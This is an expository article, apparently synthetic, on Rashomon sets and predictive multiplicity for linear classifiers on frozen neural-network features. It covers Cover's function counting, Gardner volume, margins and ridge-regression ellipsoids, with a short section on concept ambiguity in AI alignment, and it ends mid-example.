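# Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity among linear classifiers on frozen features

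## How several classifiers can fit the same labels

A Rashomon set is the collection of all models of a given kind that fit the training data about as well as the best one does. These models can still give different answers on other inputs. For most modern models, nobody can write this set down. Linear classifiers on top of a pretrained neural network are a widely used exception, because standard mathematics can describe the shape of their Rashomon set.

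A linear classifier on frozen features has two parts. The first is a large network that someone has already trained on general data, such as millions of photographs, and whose weights no longer change. Given a new photograph, it outputs a fixed list of numbers, often several hundred or several thousand, called the frozen features. The second part, the linear head, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and gives one label if the sum is above zero and the other if it is below. (With more than two classes, it computes a sum for each class and picks the class with the largest sum.) Training the head means choosing these weights. People often do this with a few dozen labelled examples, so there are far more weights than labels.

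### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose the labelled examples are photographs of cows standing on grass and camels standing on sand. The label "cow" goes with the animal, and it goes equally well with the background. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose also that the network outputs only two features: *a*, which is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and *g*, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A head with weights w_a and w_g computes

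score = w_a · a + w_g · g

and answers "cow" when the score is positive. Every cow in the training set has the features (1, 1) and every camel has (−1, −1), so the fit depends on the sum of the two weights and on nothing else.

| Head | w_a | w_g | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 (cow) |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 (camel) |
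| Half and half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 (undecided) |
| Grass counts against "cow" | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 5 (cow) |

The four heads have identical scores on the training photographs but disagree on a photograph of a cow on sand. Adding one labelled photograph of a cow on sand to the training set would break the tie between the animal head and the background head, while adding another ten thousand of cows on grass would not.

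In real features, information about the animal is spread over many numbers, and real collections usually include some cows photographed on sand. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures such in-between cases with the spurious ratio, the share of inputs on which an unintended rule agrees with the true labels. For the background rule, the ratio is 1 on the training photographs above, which is a complete spurious correlation. It would be 0.5 if half of each species stood on each surface, and 0 if all the cows were on sand and all the camels on grass. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) points out that when the ratio is 1, even requiring the best possible fit does not exclude classifiers based on the unintended attribute.

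### The Rashomon set, the version space and predictive multiplicity

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) named the "Rashomon Effect" after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts in court but tell very different stories. The effect is that a class of functions often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error. Breiman's example is a regression that uses the best five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 possible subsets of five, and generally many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration. Only two of them share a variable, the eighth, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other.

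Breiman worried mainly about explanation. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) describes the problem as not knowing which model to interpret when many fit well.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, gave the effect a formal definition. Take a class of models F and a training loss L, a number that is larger the worse a model fits the labelled data. Let "best" stand for the model in F with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is then

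{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ}

where θ, zero or greater, is the slack. Raising θ can only add members. Other authors write about "ε-level sets" or "sets of good models" and mean much the same thing, as Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, found in a review of 80 papers. Their own definition is wider, and requires models to perform alike on every metric a developer cares about.

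The analyst has to choose the slack θ. Setting it to zero would exclude a head that does slightly worse on a small training set, even though that head may well perform better in use. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, recommend a slack large enough that the set probably includes the model that would perform best after deployment. The analyst can estimate this slack by cross-validation, for example.

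The version space is an older and stricter idea. It is the set of all rules consistent with every training label. Mitchell introduced it in *Version Spaces* (1977) in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Each new training instance eliminates the candidate rules that conflict with it. *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) defines the disagreement region of a version space as all inputs to which at least two of its members give different labels. Such an input is an ambiguous point, and the same definition works for a Rashomon set.

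Let L be the share of the n training labels that a head gets wrong, and suppose some head gets them all right. With θ = 0 the Rashomon set is the version space, and with θ = 1/n it also includes every head that makes a single mistake. This matters when labels contain errors, because lecture notes from Michigan Tech warn that a version space cannot tolerate misclassified examples and might collapse, leaving no rule in the class that fits all the labels. Linear heads on long feature vectors tend to have the opposite problem, because they have so many weights that they can usually fit a handful of labels exactly, including a wrong one.

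Predictive multiplicity is the situation in which models that fit about equally well give conflicting predictions for the same input. Marx and colleagues, who defined the term, illustrate it with 100 points at the corners of a square, 25 to a corner, where diagonally opposite corners have the same label. No straight line separates the classes. Four different linear classifiers each get 75 points right, which is the best possible, and any two of the four disagree on 50 points. In this example the conflict is over the training data themselves. The cow and camel heads agree on every training photograph and conflict only elsewhere, so a check on the labelled data alone would miss the problem. (Numerical measures of how much a set disagrees come later.)

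### Why freezing the features helps

A whole neural network has a Rashomon set too, but finding all its members is computationally infeasible, according to *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026). This is partly because a deep network's loss, as a function of its weights, has many separate valleys, and the Rashomon set can include models from several of them. The common substitute is to train the network many times from different random starting weights and keep the runs that perform well. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this collection an "empirical Rashomon set" and stresses that it contains only the near-optimal models that the chosen training procedures can reach.

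With frozen features and a linear head the valleys disappear. Write z for the features of an input (with an extra 1 at the end, to take care of the constant), w for the weights and y = ±1 for the label. A standard choice of loss on one example is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·z)). It is convex in w, which means that the loss of a blend of two heads is never higher than the same blend of their losses. If w₁ and w₂ both belong to the Rashomon set, then for any t between 0 and 1

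L(t w₁ + (1 − t) w₂) ≤ t L(w₁) + (1 − t) L(w₂) ≤ L(best) + θ

and the blend belongs to the set as well. So the set is one solid piece, without holes or islands.

Convexity also makes it easy to check whether all heads in the set agree on a single input, without training many of them. The score w·z of a new photograph is linear in w, so as w ranges over the set, the score ranges over an interval. Minimising and maximising the score over the set, both convex optimisation problems, gives the ends of this interval. If the interval reaches both sides of zero, the photograph is an ambiguous point. If it lies wholly on one side, every head in the set gives the same answer.

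When a head can fit all the labels, scaling up its weights keeps lowering the logistic loss, so no best head exists. The usual fix is to add a penalty on large weights, such as (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss. In the cow example, this penalty favours spreading the weight evenly, so the best head has weights (s/2, s/2) for some total s. The animal head (s, 0) and the background head (0, s) each have a loss that is higher by λs²/4, so a Rashomon set with that much slack still includes both. The penalty breaks the exact tie without adding any information about which concept was meant.

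Convexity also depends on the loss. Users usually care about the number of mistakes, but minimizing it is not a convex problem. Marx and colleagues warn that models with a near-optimal convex loss can differ substantially from models with a near-optimal error rate, so disagreement calculated among the first group may overstate or understate disagreement among the second.

Without the restriction to linear heads, freezing the features would not be enough to let us find every classifier that fits the labels. *DirectProbe* (2021) considers all possible classifiers on a fixed representation, concludes that finding the full set is impossible, and approximates it with piecewise linear boundaries.

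### Concept ambiguity, novelty and label noise

A classifier can be unreliable on an input for different reasons, and only some of them concern what the labels meant.

A photograph of a cow on sand is a case of concept ambiguity. The training labels are consistent with two meaningful concepts, "cow" and "grassy scene", which imply different labels for this photograph. If all the training pictures were taken on sunny afternoons, a cow on grass photographed by moonlight is novel, perhaps very novel, but the two concepts agree on it because it shows both a cow and grass. Label noise is an error in the data, such as when a hurried annotator labels a camel "cow". That error is not evidence about whether "cow" was supposed to mean the animal or the scene.

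The three are distinct, though each can coincide with a large Rashomon set. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) emphasizes that noise in the world increases the variance of the loss, which produces many good models. The paper adds that the effect may not exist to the same extent in problems without noise. Noise does not explain the cow example, where every label is correct, the classes are perfectly predictable, and the heads tie exactly.

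Ganesh and colleagues offer a more useful division here. Developers lose some information when they represent a complex world as a random process, and that loss is irreducible. They also lose information because they have only a finite sample from the process, and better data can reduce that loss. The cow example is closer to the second kind, but a larger sample from the same source would not help, because the source never produces a cow on sand.

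If the pretrained network produced identical features for a cow on sand and a camel on sand, no classifier using those features could tell them apart. The problem would be in the features, so no labels could fix it.

### Specifying a goal by example

Concept ambiguity has received particular attention in AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their operators intend. People often cannot define what they want and can only give examples. Someone who trains a system on videos of happy people may mean "make people happy", but the data fit "make videos of happy people" just as well.

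*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists "inductive ambiguity identification" among eight research problems. The aim is a system that detects when its training data badly underdetermine how to classify a new case, and then consults a person. The paper retells an old parable about a network built to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did remarkably well until researchers found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. The researchers needed a warning that the data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days.

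Ordinary requests for more labels do not necessarily produce that warning. If a program treats brightness as the right concept and searches only for the boundary, it might ask its user to label images of medium brightness. Those labels would make the brightness rule more precise. To expose the ambiguity, the program has to keep both rules as candidates and pick an image on which they conflict, such as an American tank in the sun.

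This problem overlaps with that of coping with inputs unlike the training data, and Taylor and colleagues regard the two as the same underlying challenge. The cases above suggest treating them separately. A novelty detector could flag the moonlit cow even though there is no ambiguity to ask about. It could also miss the cow on sand, where each feature has a value familiar from training and only the combination is new.

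In the wider problem, called *model splintering*, features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in the move to another. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept from the old model to the new one, by first generating possible extensions and then choosing among them. Some algorithms generate the extensions by training several heads at once. When the features are frozen, the network's description of the world doesn't change, and only the label splinters. For example, "cow" covered an animal and a background that always appeared together, but the new photographs show them separately.

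A person can immediately tell us whether a photo of a cow on sand shows a cow, but they may not be able to tell us what "liberty" should mean in circumstances nobody has yet considered, because their own concept of it may not yet cover those cases.

A large Rashomon set does not prove that there is a sensible question to ask about which concept was meant. The head with weights 3 and −2 fits the photographs perfectly but corresponds to no concept anyone would have meant, and a feature vector with a thousand entries allows many such heads. We therefore need to know how large the set of heads that fit a given collection of labels is, how to describe or search it without listing its members, and what, if anything, we can infer from its size about whether the labels determine which concept was meant.

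## Theory of exact fit: how often perfect classifiers disagree on a new point

The easiest Rashomon set to count is the version space, which contains only the heads that get every training label right. Thomas Cover worked out in the 1960s how often these heads can disagree about a new input. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) showed that when the labels are random, a "large number" of training examples does not guarantee that a linear classifier will give an unambiguous answer to the next one, as engineers at the time generally believed it would.

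### Counting the labellings a hyperplane can produce

Take N training inputs with d features each, and start with heads that have no constant term. The inputs with a score of exactly zero then form a hyperplane through the origin, which is a line if d = 2 and a plane if d = 3. There are 2^N ways to hand out two labels among N inputs. The number of these labellings that some hyperplane can produce is

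C(N, d) = 2 · Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} binom(N−1, k)

where binom(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N−1, and is zero if k is larger than N−1. The formula requires the inputs to be in general position, meaning that no feature vector among any d of them is a weighted sum of the others. Features drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet this condition with probability one. Apart from that, the positions of the inputs make no difference.

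The proof adds one input at a time. Suppose a hyperplane produces a certain labelling of the first N inputs, and a new input y arrives. If some hyperplane that produces this labelling also passes through y, we can tilt it slightly in either direction to give y either label without changing the others, so the old labelling extends to two new ones. If no such hyperplane passes through y, all the hyperplanes that produce this labelling give y the same label, so the old labelling extends to only one.

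To count the labellings that grow into two, note that a hyperplane forced through y has one less degree of freedom. It can produce exactly as many labellings as a hyperplane in a space with one dimension fewer. Therefore

C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

with C(1, d) = 2, since a single input can have either label. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, applies this rule repeatedly and obtains the sum of binomials above, in the same way that Pascal's triangle builds up.

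When N is no larger than d, the sum includes every binomial and C(N, d) = 2^N, so a head can fit any labelling. At N = 2d it can fit exactly half of all labellings. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, calls 2d the natural capacity. If randomly labelled inputs arrive one by one, a head can fit 2d of them on average before it first fails.

### When the new point is ambiguous

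A new input y is an ambiguous point exactly when some hyperplane that fits the training labels passes through it. We have just seen one direction. For the other, suppose two heads fit the labels and disagree on y. If we gradually blend one into the other, every blend still fits the labels, and the score of y goes from positive to negative. At some blend the score is therefore zero, which means that blend's hyperplane passes through y.

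Most heads do have a constant term, or threshold. It acts as the weight on one extra feature, so these heads can produce C(N, d+1) labellings. Forcing the hyperplane through y removes one degree of freedom and leaves C(N, d). If each labelling that a head can fit is equally likely, the probability that y is ambiguous is

C(N, d) / C(N, d+1)

With two features and four training points, perfect classifiers can disagree on a new point for 8 of the 14 labellings that a straight line can produce, or 57%. To check this by hand, suppose the training points are the corners of a square. They have 16 labellings, and a straight line can produce all but the two in which adjacent corners always differ. Place the new point inside the square, to the right of the centre and a little above it, and rotate a line about it through half a turn. The line passes over each corner once and divides the corners in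 four ways: top from bottom, left from right, the lower right corner from the rest, and the upper right corner from the rest. Each division allows two labellings, depending on which side is positive, which gives the eight. In the other six, either all four corners have the same label or one of the two left corners differs from the rest, and every line that fits gives the new point the majority label.

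With ten training points in the plane, the probability falls to 20/92, or 22%. For large d it depends only on the number of labels per feature, N/d, and Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, restate Cover's limit as follows:

- If N/d is at most 2, the probability tends to 1.
- If N/d is above 2, it tends to 1 / (N/d − 1).

The second line holds because, when N is well above 2d, the binomial terms in each sum increase, and each is roughly d/(N − d) times the next. C(N, d) is the sum for C(N, d+1) without its last and largest term, so it is roughly d/(N − d) times C(N, d+1).

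Many image and text networks output 768 features. For a head with a threshold on 768 features, the formulas give:

| Labels | Share of random labellings that a head can fit | Probability that a new point is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 768 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,538 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 2,304 | about 10⁻⁵⁸ | 0.50 |
| 8,448 | below 10⁻¹⁴⁰⁰ | 0.10 |

With 100 labels, every new point in general position is ambiguous. Reducing the share of ambiguous points to a tenth takes about 8,450 labels, assuming the labeled inputs are drawn at random rather than chosen for their ambiguity.

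The middle column is a reason for caution about the last one. Cover noted that ambiguity remains likely even after the chance of fitting the training labels has dropped towards zero. The 10% in the bottom row is an average over labellings that random labelling would almost never produce. If a head fits 8,448 real labels, the labels are related to the features, and the formula doesn't account for how that relation affects the next input.

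### Weights that no training example can check

A second argument applies to small training sets and does not use random labels. It starts from the fact that 100 feature vectors span at most 100 of the 768 dimensions.

We can write the weights of a head as w = u + v, where u lies in the span of the training features and v is orthogonal to all of them, meaning that v lies in the null space of the training data. (If the head has a threshold, the constant 1 counts as a feature.) The score of a training input z is w·z = u·z, because v·z = 0. Replacing v with any other vector in the null space therefore leaves every training score unchanged. Häberle and Bölcskei use the same split in one of their proofs.

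A new input x also has two parts, x∥ inside the span and x⊥ outside it, and its score is u·x∥ + v·x⊥. The labels say nothing about the second term. If we limit the total weight norm ‖w‖ to B, then v can have a length of up to √(B² − ‖u‖²), and the score of x can be anywhere in the interval

u·x∥ ± ‖x⊥‖ · √(B² − ‖u‖²)

The width of the interval is proportional to the length of x⊥. Without a limit on the norm, any x even slightly outside the span can get either label.

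In the cow example, the training photographs span only the diagonal through (1, 1), so the null space consists of multiples of (1, −1). All four heads in the earlier table have the form (½, ½) + c·(1, −1). The animal head has c = ½, the background head has c = −½, and the odd head with weights 3 and −2 has c = 2.5. A cow on sand has features (1, −1), which lie in the null space, and its score is 2c. Heads with positive c, half of all possible values, therefore label it a cow, and the other half label it a camel.

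A photograph of a cow on slightly patchy grass, with features (1, 0.8), has a score of 0.9 + 0.2c, which is negative only if c is below −4.5. At c = −4.5 the weights are (−4, 5), with a norm of 6.4, compared with 1 for the animal head and the background head. Both this photograph and the previous one are ambiguous points by Cover's definition. Under a fairly generous limit on the norm, the remaining classifiers would all agree on this photograph but could still disagree on the previous one.

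### Random labels, clusters and margins

Cover stated that the 1964 report left out the "bunching" of examples by category and the tendency of training methods to place the boundary midway between the classes. Later writers objected particularly to the first omission. Gluck, Pavel and Henkle wrote that bounds like Cover's are too broad for analysing a particular categorization because they hold for all possible ones. The pattern-recognition blog 37steps points out that similar objects tend to lie close together and belong to the same class, so the configurations produced by random labels are very improbable in practice.

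The objection to Cover's assumption about the labels starts to matter only when the number of labels exceeds roughly the number of features. All perfect linear classifiers label a new point positive exactly when a line segment to it from some point in the convex hull of the negative examples passes through the convex hull of the positive examples. The same is true for negatives with the roles reversed. With 100 training points in 768 dimensions, the points that satisfy either condition lie in a flat slice of at most 99 dimensions. A new point in general position falls outside this slice, so perfect classifiers disagree on it, whether the training labels are random, clustered or sensible.

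Above that number, clustering alone does not eliminate dissenting heads. Even if the training cows form a tight group far from the camels, a hyperplane that passes very close to the training cows can put a new cow at the edge of the group on the camel side. Requiring a margin, a minimum distance between the boundary and the nearest training example, rules out such hyperplanes. In *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, Clark and Sompolinsky (2024) define the margin as 1/‖w‖, with the weights scaled so that every training example scores at least 1 on its correct side. Limiting the weight norm is then the same as requiring a margin. The best head for the cow photographs, (½, ½), has a margin of 1.41, and the animal and background heads each have a margin of 1. A head that calls the cow on patchy grass a camel must have a margin below 0.16.

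A margin helps much less if the features have no clusters. Clark and Sompolinsky rederive a formula for the largest number of random labels per feature, α, that a head can fit with margin κ:

1/α = average of max(0, κ − z)², where z is a standard normal random number

Here κ is the distance to the boundary for features with mean zero and variance one. When κ = 0, the average is ½, which gives Cover's capacity of two labels per feature. When κ = 1, the average is about 1.92 and the capacity drops to 0.52 labels per feature, or roughly 400 labels for 768 features.

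We can also use the formula to calculate how much the largest possible margin shrinks when a head must also fit a new point. For 100 random points in 768 dimensions, the largest margin is about 2.58. Adding a new random point, with either label, reduces it to about 2.57, so heads with nearly the largest possible margin can still disagree on that point. Requiring a large margin therefore determines the labels of new inputs that resemble the training examples of one class, but barely constrains the labels of inputs that point in directions the training examples don't share.

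More labels of the same kind may not help either. Cover showed in 1965 that, for an infinite random set of separable examples, an average of 2d extreme examples are enough to determine the whole set of separating surfaces.

### Data with structure

Two newer lines of work keep Cover's method and change the assumption about the data.

Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, consider objects that come in several variants, such as one animal photographed from different angles, and count only the labellings that give all variants of an object the same label. For pairs, the calculation needs one new quantity, the probability that a random hyperplane through the origin leaves both variants on the same side:

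Ψ(ρ) = (2/π) · arctan √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two variants. Repeating Cover's step for each member of the new pair gives a recursion with three terms instead of two:

C(N+1, d) = Ψ·C(N, d) + C(N, d−1) + (1 − Ψ)·C(N, d−2)

From this they derive a capacity of about 2/(3 − 2Ψ) pairs per feature. The capacity is 1 for variants at right angles (Ψ = ½), about 1.55 for variants with a cosine of 0.9, and Cover's 2 for variants that coincide. They tested the formula by training linear classifiers on random pairs, and found deviations of less than 1% with as few as five features. They also give a formula for any number of variants, which needs only the probability that a random hyperplane leaves each additional variant on the same side as the earlier ones.

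The paper is about capacity rather than ambiguity, but the two are connected. Below capacity, a head can fit nearly any labels for the existing objects plus one more, so the new object can still have either label. Requiring variants of an object to agree makes ambiguity start to fall sooner, at about 768 pairs instead of 1,536 single points if the variants are at right angles. This requirement makes no difference with 100 labelled photographs and 768 features, because even seven variants of each photograph give only 700 vectors, which leaves at least 68 dimensions outside their span.

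Häberle and Bölcskei study data that fill only a small part of the feature space. They divide the data into components and count the dimensions each one spans. If the training inputs and the new input all belong to one component that spans s dimensions, the probability of ambiguity for heads without a threshold is C(N, s−1)/C(N, s), regardless of the total number of features. For example, if the 768-dimensional feature vectors of all the relevant photographs lay in a 20-dimensional subspace, 100 labels would reduce the ambiguity rate to about 23%, and about 210 labels to 10%.

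The number of labels needed depends on the dimension of the data's span, which can be larger than the dimension of the data themselves. A circle around the origin is a one-dimensional curve, but it spans a plane, and a curve that keeps bending in new directions could span all 768 dimensions. So even if photographs vary in only a few ways, a few labels may not be enough.

The result for several components is less encouraging. If the new input comes from a component outside the span of the components in the training data, it is ambiguous with probability one, however many labels there are. The cow on sand is an example, because every training photograph lies on the diagonal.

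Real features usually vary a little in almost every direction, so a large training set may span the whole space and leave no direction completely unconstrained. But the training features vary only slightly along some directions, and a head can put a large weight on those without changing the training scores much. How large the weight can be depends on the limit on the norm, or on the slack if we also admit heads that do not fit perfectly.

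### How much of the set dissents

A point is ambiguous if even one head that fits the training data gives it a different label. Someone deciding whether to trust a classifier would also want to know how common such disagreement is among the heads that fit.

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner introduced a suitable measure in the late 1980s. Multiplying all the weights of a head without a threshold by the same positive number does not change the labels it assigns, so we can give every head the same norm and treat the heads as points on a sphere. *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) defines the Gardner volume as the fraction of this sphere whose heads classify every training input correctly. This is the probability that a head picked uniformly at random from the sphere fits all the labels.

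With two features, the sphere is a circle. The heads that fit the cow photographs are those with w_a + w_g > 0, which make up half the circle, so the Gardner volume is ½. Half of these heads classify the cow on sand as a camel. Only 3.5% of them classify the cow on patchy grass as a camel, because its features (1, 0.8) are only 6.3 degrees from the training direction and the fitting heads span 180 degrees. Gardner's volume therefore distinguishes the sand and patchy-grass photographs, which Cover's definition puts in the same category.

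In many dimensions, the volume of the set of perfect heads is normally tiny, and it is a poor guide to how much those heads agree. Each training input cuts the sphere of heads in two, and N of them cut it into C(N, d) regions, one for every labelling that a head can produce. The regions together make up the whole sphere, so their average share is 1/C(N, d). With 100 labels and 768 features, that is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, yet as we have seen, the labels still leave every new point in general position ambiguous. According to *Pattern capacity of a single quantum perceptron* (2021), the volume shrinks exponentially with the number of features at any fixed number of labels per feature below capacity, and faster than that above it.

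The overlap q, the cosine of the angle between two heads drawn at random from the fitting region, is a better guide to how often they disagree on a new point. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) explains that typical solutions are nearly uncorrelated, with q close to 0, when there are few labels per feature. As the number of labels per feature grows, q rises and reaches 1 at capacity, where the fitting region has shrunk to a point.

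We can turn q into a rate of disagreement. Two heads at an angle φ give different labels to an input in a random direction with probability φ/π. (This is Rotondo and colleagues' Ψ with the roles of heads and inputs exchanged.) For a small number of random labels, q is about (2/π)·(N/d), which is 0.08 for 100 labels and 768 features. Two heads picked at random from those that fit all 100 labels would disagree on about 47% of random new inputs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

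Near capacity, with slightly fewer than two random labels per feature, almost every new point is still ambiguous in Cover's sense, but q is close to 1 and two typical heads almost always agree. At q = 0.99, they disagree on only 4.5% of random inputs. An ambiguity rate of 100% is therefore compatible with anything from almost complete agreement between typical heads to agreement little better than chance.

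Gardner obtained these results with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, rederived them without it. Shcherbina and Tirozzi (2001), in *On the Volume of the Intersection of a Sphere*, then proved the formula for the volume, and Stojnic (2013), in *Another look at the Gardner problem*, gave a simpler proof of many of the known results. These results assume random inputs with random labels, and heads picked uniformly from the sphere. Actual training tends to favour small weights and large margins rather than picking heads uniformly, so the heads that people obtain in practice may agree more often than the volume suggests, even when they are all wrong about which concept was meant.

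## Theory of near fit: the set as an ellipsoid

Cover's counts include every head that gets the training labels right, with no penalty for a boundary that almost touches a training example. If we instead measure fit with a smooth loss, we can define the Rashomon set as all heads whose loss is close to the minimum. For ridge regression, this set is exactly an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions. For logistic regression, it is approximately one. In both cases, a short formula gives the lowest and highest scores that any head in the set assigns to a new input.

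### The exact case: ridge regression

Ridge regression codes the labels as +1 and −1, trains a head to output scores close to them, and penalises large weights. Let the rows of a matrix X be the feature vectors of the training inputs, and let y be the vector of their labels. The loss is

L(w) = ‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Let ŵ be the head with the lowest loss. For a head that differs from ŵ by δ, multiplying out the squares gives

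L(ŵ + δ) = L(ŵ) + 2δᵀ[Xᵀ(Xŵ − y) + λŵ] + δᵀ(XᵀX + λI)δ

The expression in square brackets is half the gradient of the loss at ŵ, which is zero because ŵ is the minimum. The Rashomon set with slack θ therefore consists of the heads that satisfy

(w − ŵ)ᵀ(XᵀX + λI)(w − ŵ) ≤ θ

The set is an ellipsoid centred on ŵ. We write H for XᵀX + λI. The axes of the ellipsoid are the principal directions of the training features, and the half-length of the i-th axis is √(θ/(σᵢ² + λ)), where σᵢ² is the sum of the squared projections of the training features onto that axis. The ellipsoid is therefore long in directions where the training features vary little. In directions outside the span of the training features, σᵢ is zero and only the penalty limits the weights, to a distance of √(θ/λ) from ŵ.

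Multiplying the half-lengths together gives the volume of the set, which Semenova and colleagues call the Rashomon volume. For a head with p weights it is

V = (πθ)^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1) · Π 1/√(σᵢ² + λ)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

The labels affect only the ellipsoid's centre, ŵ. If we kept the photographs and reassigned the labels "cow" and "camel" at random, the ellipsoid would move but keep its size and shape. Semenova and colleagues point this out and add that ridge regression is unusual in this respect. For a fixed slack, we therefore cannot use the volume of a ridge Rashomon set to judge whether the labels determine which concept was meant.

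The volume also depends heavily on choices that have little to do with the data. With 100 labels and 768 features, at least 668 directions have σᵢ = 0, so lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the volume by more than 10³³⁴. Raising θ by 1% multiplies it by 46. With no penalty, the volume is infinite. Semenova and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the features with their most significant principal components.

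The set's volume also depends on the units of the features. If we multiply one feature by ten, dividing the corresponding weight in each head by ten leaves its predictions unchanged. If we also adjust the penalty to match, the set contains exactly the same classifiers as before, but its volume is ten times smaller.

### The Rashomon ratio

Semenova and colleagues compare classes of models using the Rashomon ratio, which is the Rashomon volume divided by the volume of the whole class. The class of linear heads with unrestricted weights has infinite volume, so the analyst has to choose a probability distribution over heads. The ratio is then the probability that a head drawn from this distribution belongs to the Rashomon set. Gardner's volume is an example of this ratio, with heads drawn uniformly from a sphere and no mistakes allowed.

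Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, study the ratio for affine classifiers, which are linear classifiers with a threshold. Their data come from two equally common Gaussian classes with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and means on opposite sides of the origin, equally far from it. They draw the weights and threshold uniformly from a sphere. A classifier belongs to the set if its true error rate, rather than its error on a training sample, is within 5 percentage points of the lowest possible.

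When the two means coincide, every classifier is wrong half the time and the ratio is 1. As the means move apart, the ratio falls, then rises towards 1 again because almost any boundary near the origin separates two very distant classes. (The error formula assumes that no classifier has the two labels swapped. If classifiers with swapped labels counted as failures, the ratio for distant classes would tend to ½.) A ratio close to 1 can therefore mean either that the features contain no information about the label or that they make the task trivial. Researchers disagree about what else a large ratio implies.

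Coupkova and Boutin prove that the minimum between these extremes is above zero. With one feature, it occurs when the means are about 2 apart. Boundaries within 0.67 of the midpoint then qualify, and direct calculation gives a ratio of 0.37, close to the 0.36 they estimated from 1,000 random classifiers. Their estimate of the minimum is 0.18 for two features and about 0.001 for ten. The estimate for ten features corresponds to one success in 1,000 draws, and their error margin is ±0.05, so the ratio is small but its exact size is unknown. The ratio falls as the number of features grows because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the line between the means.

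These values depend on how we draw the classifiers, a choice that Coupkova and Boutin describe as largely arbitrary. If we drew the boundary in the one-feature problem uniformly between −2 and 2, the minimum ratio would be about 0.33. If we drew it uniformly between −10 and 10, the ratio would be below 0.07.

Estimating a ratio by random sampling is easy unless the ratio is tiny. Semenova and colleagues use a standard inequality which implies that about 18,400 random heads are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. An error of 0.01 is far too large when the ratio is 10⁻³⁰. For small sets, they suggest importance sampling, which draws more models from the region likely to contain good ones and then corrects for the uneven sampling.

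Semenova and colleagues also define a pattern Rashomon ratio, which doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. It is the number of distinct labellings of the training inputs that models in the set produce, divided by the number that all models in the class can produce. For linear heads, the denominator is Cover's count. With 100 labels and 768 features in general position, a head can produce all 2¹⁰⁰ labellings. If the slack permits one mistake, the set produces 101 of them, the correct one and the 100 that differ from it in one place. The ratio is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ for any such features and any labels, so it also can't be used to tell which concept the labels meant.

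### The range of scores on one input

For a particular input x, the useful quantity is the range of scores that the set allows. The score of a head ŵ + δ is ŵ·x + δ·x, so we need the largest value of δ·x when δᵀHδ is at most θ. Substituting δ = H^(−1/2)u turns the ellipsoid into a ball, in which u can have any length up to √θ. The product δ·x becomes u·(H^(−1/2)x), which is largest when u points in the same direction as H^(−1/2)x. The scores therefore fill the interval

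ŵ·x ± √(θ · xᵀH⁻¹x)

and the two heads that produce its ends are

ŵ ± √θ · H⁻¹x / √(xᵀH⁻¹x)

As before, x is ambiguous if this interval reaches both sides of zero.

Unlike the volume, this interval stays the same if we rescale a feature and adjust the penalty to match. It is also much less sensitive to the slack, since raising θ by 1% widens it by about 0.5%.

Statisticians call xᵀH⁻¹x the leverage of x. It is small if x points in a direction in which the training inputs varied a lot, and large if x points in a direction they barely covered. If x has a component outside the span of the training features, with length ‖x⊥‖, that component adds ‖x⊥‖²/λ to the leverage. Leverage doesn't depend on the labels, so for ridge regression the width of the interval is a novelty score that measures how much x differs from the training inputs, and the labels affect only the midpoint ŵ·x.

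### An illustration with three features

As a made-up example, suppose there are 20 training photographs, ten of cows (+1) and ten of camels (−1), and three features. The first feature describes the animal's shape and the second describes the background, and each equals the label plus noise with variance 0.01. The third, say the picture's graininess, is only noise with the same variance. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that within the sample the noise in each feature is uncorrelated with the labels and with the noise in the other features. Let λ = 0.1 and θ = 0.2.

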